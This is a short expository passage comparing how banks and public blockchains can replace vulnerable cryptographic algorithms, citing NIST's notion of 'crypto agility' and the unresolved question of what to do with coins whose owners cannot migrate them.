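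Banks use much of the same cryptography and would be vulnerable too. But a bank can reverse a forged payment, and it can replace its algorithms on its own authority. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls the ability to replace algorithms while keeping a system running securely "crypto agility". To replace the algorithms in a public blockchain, developers have to write new rules, most of the network has to adopt them, and then every owner has to move their coins to a new kind of key. Owners who have died or lost their old keys cannot move theirs. The existing rules don't cover what to do with those coins, so the other users will have to decide whether to freeze them or leave them for the first person who can forge a signature.
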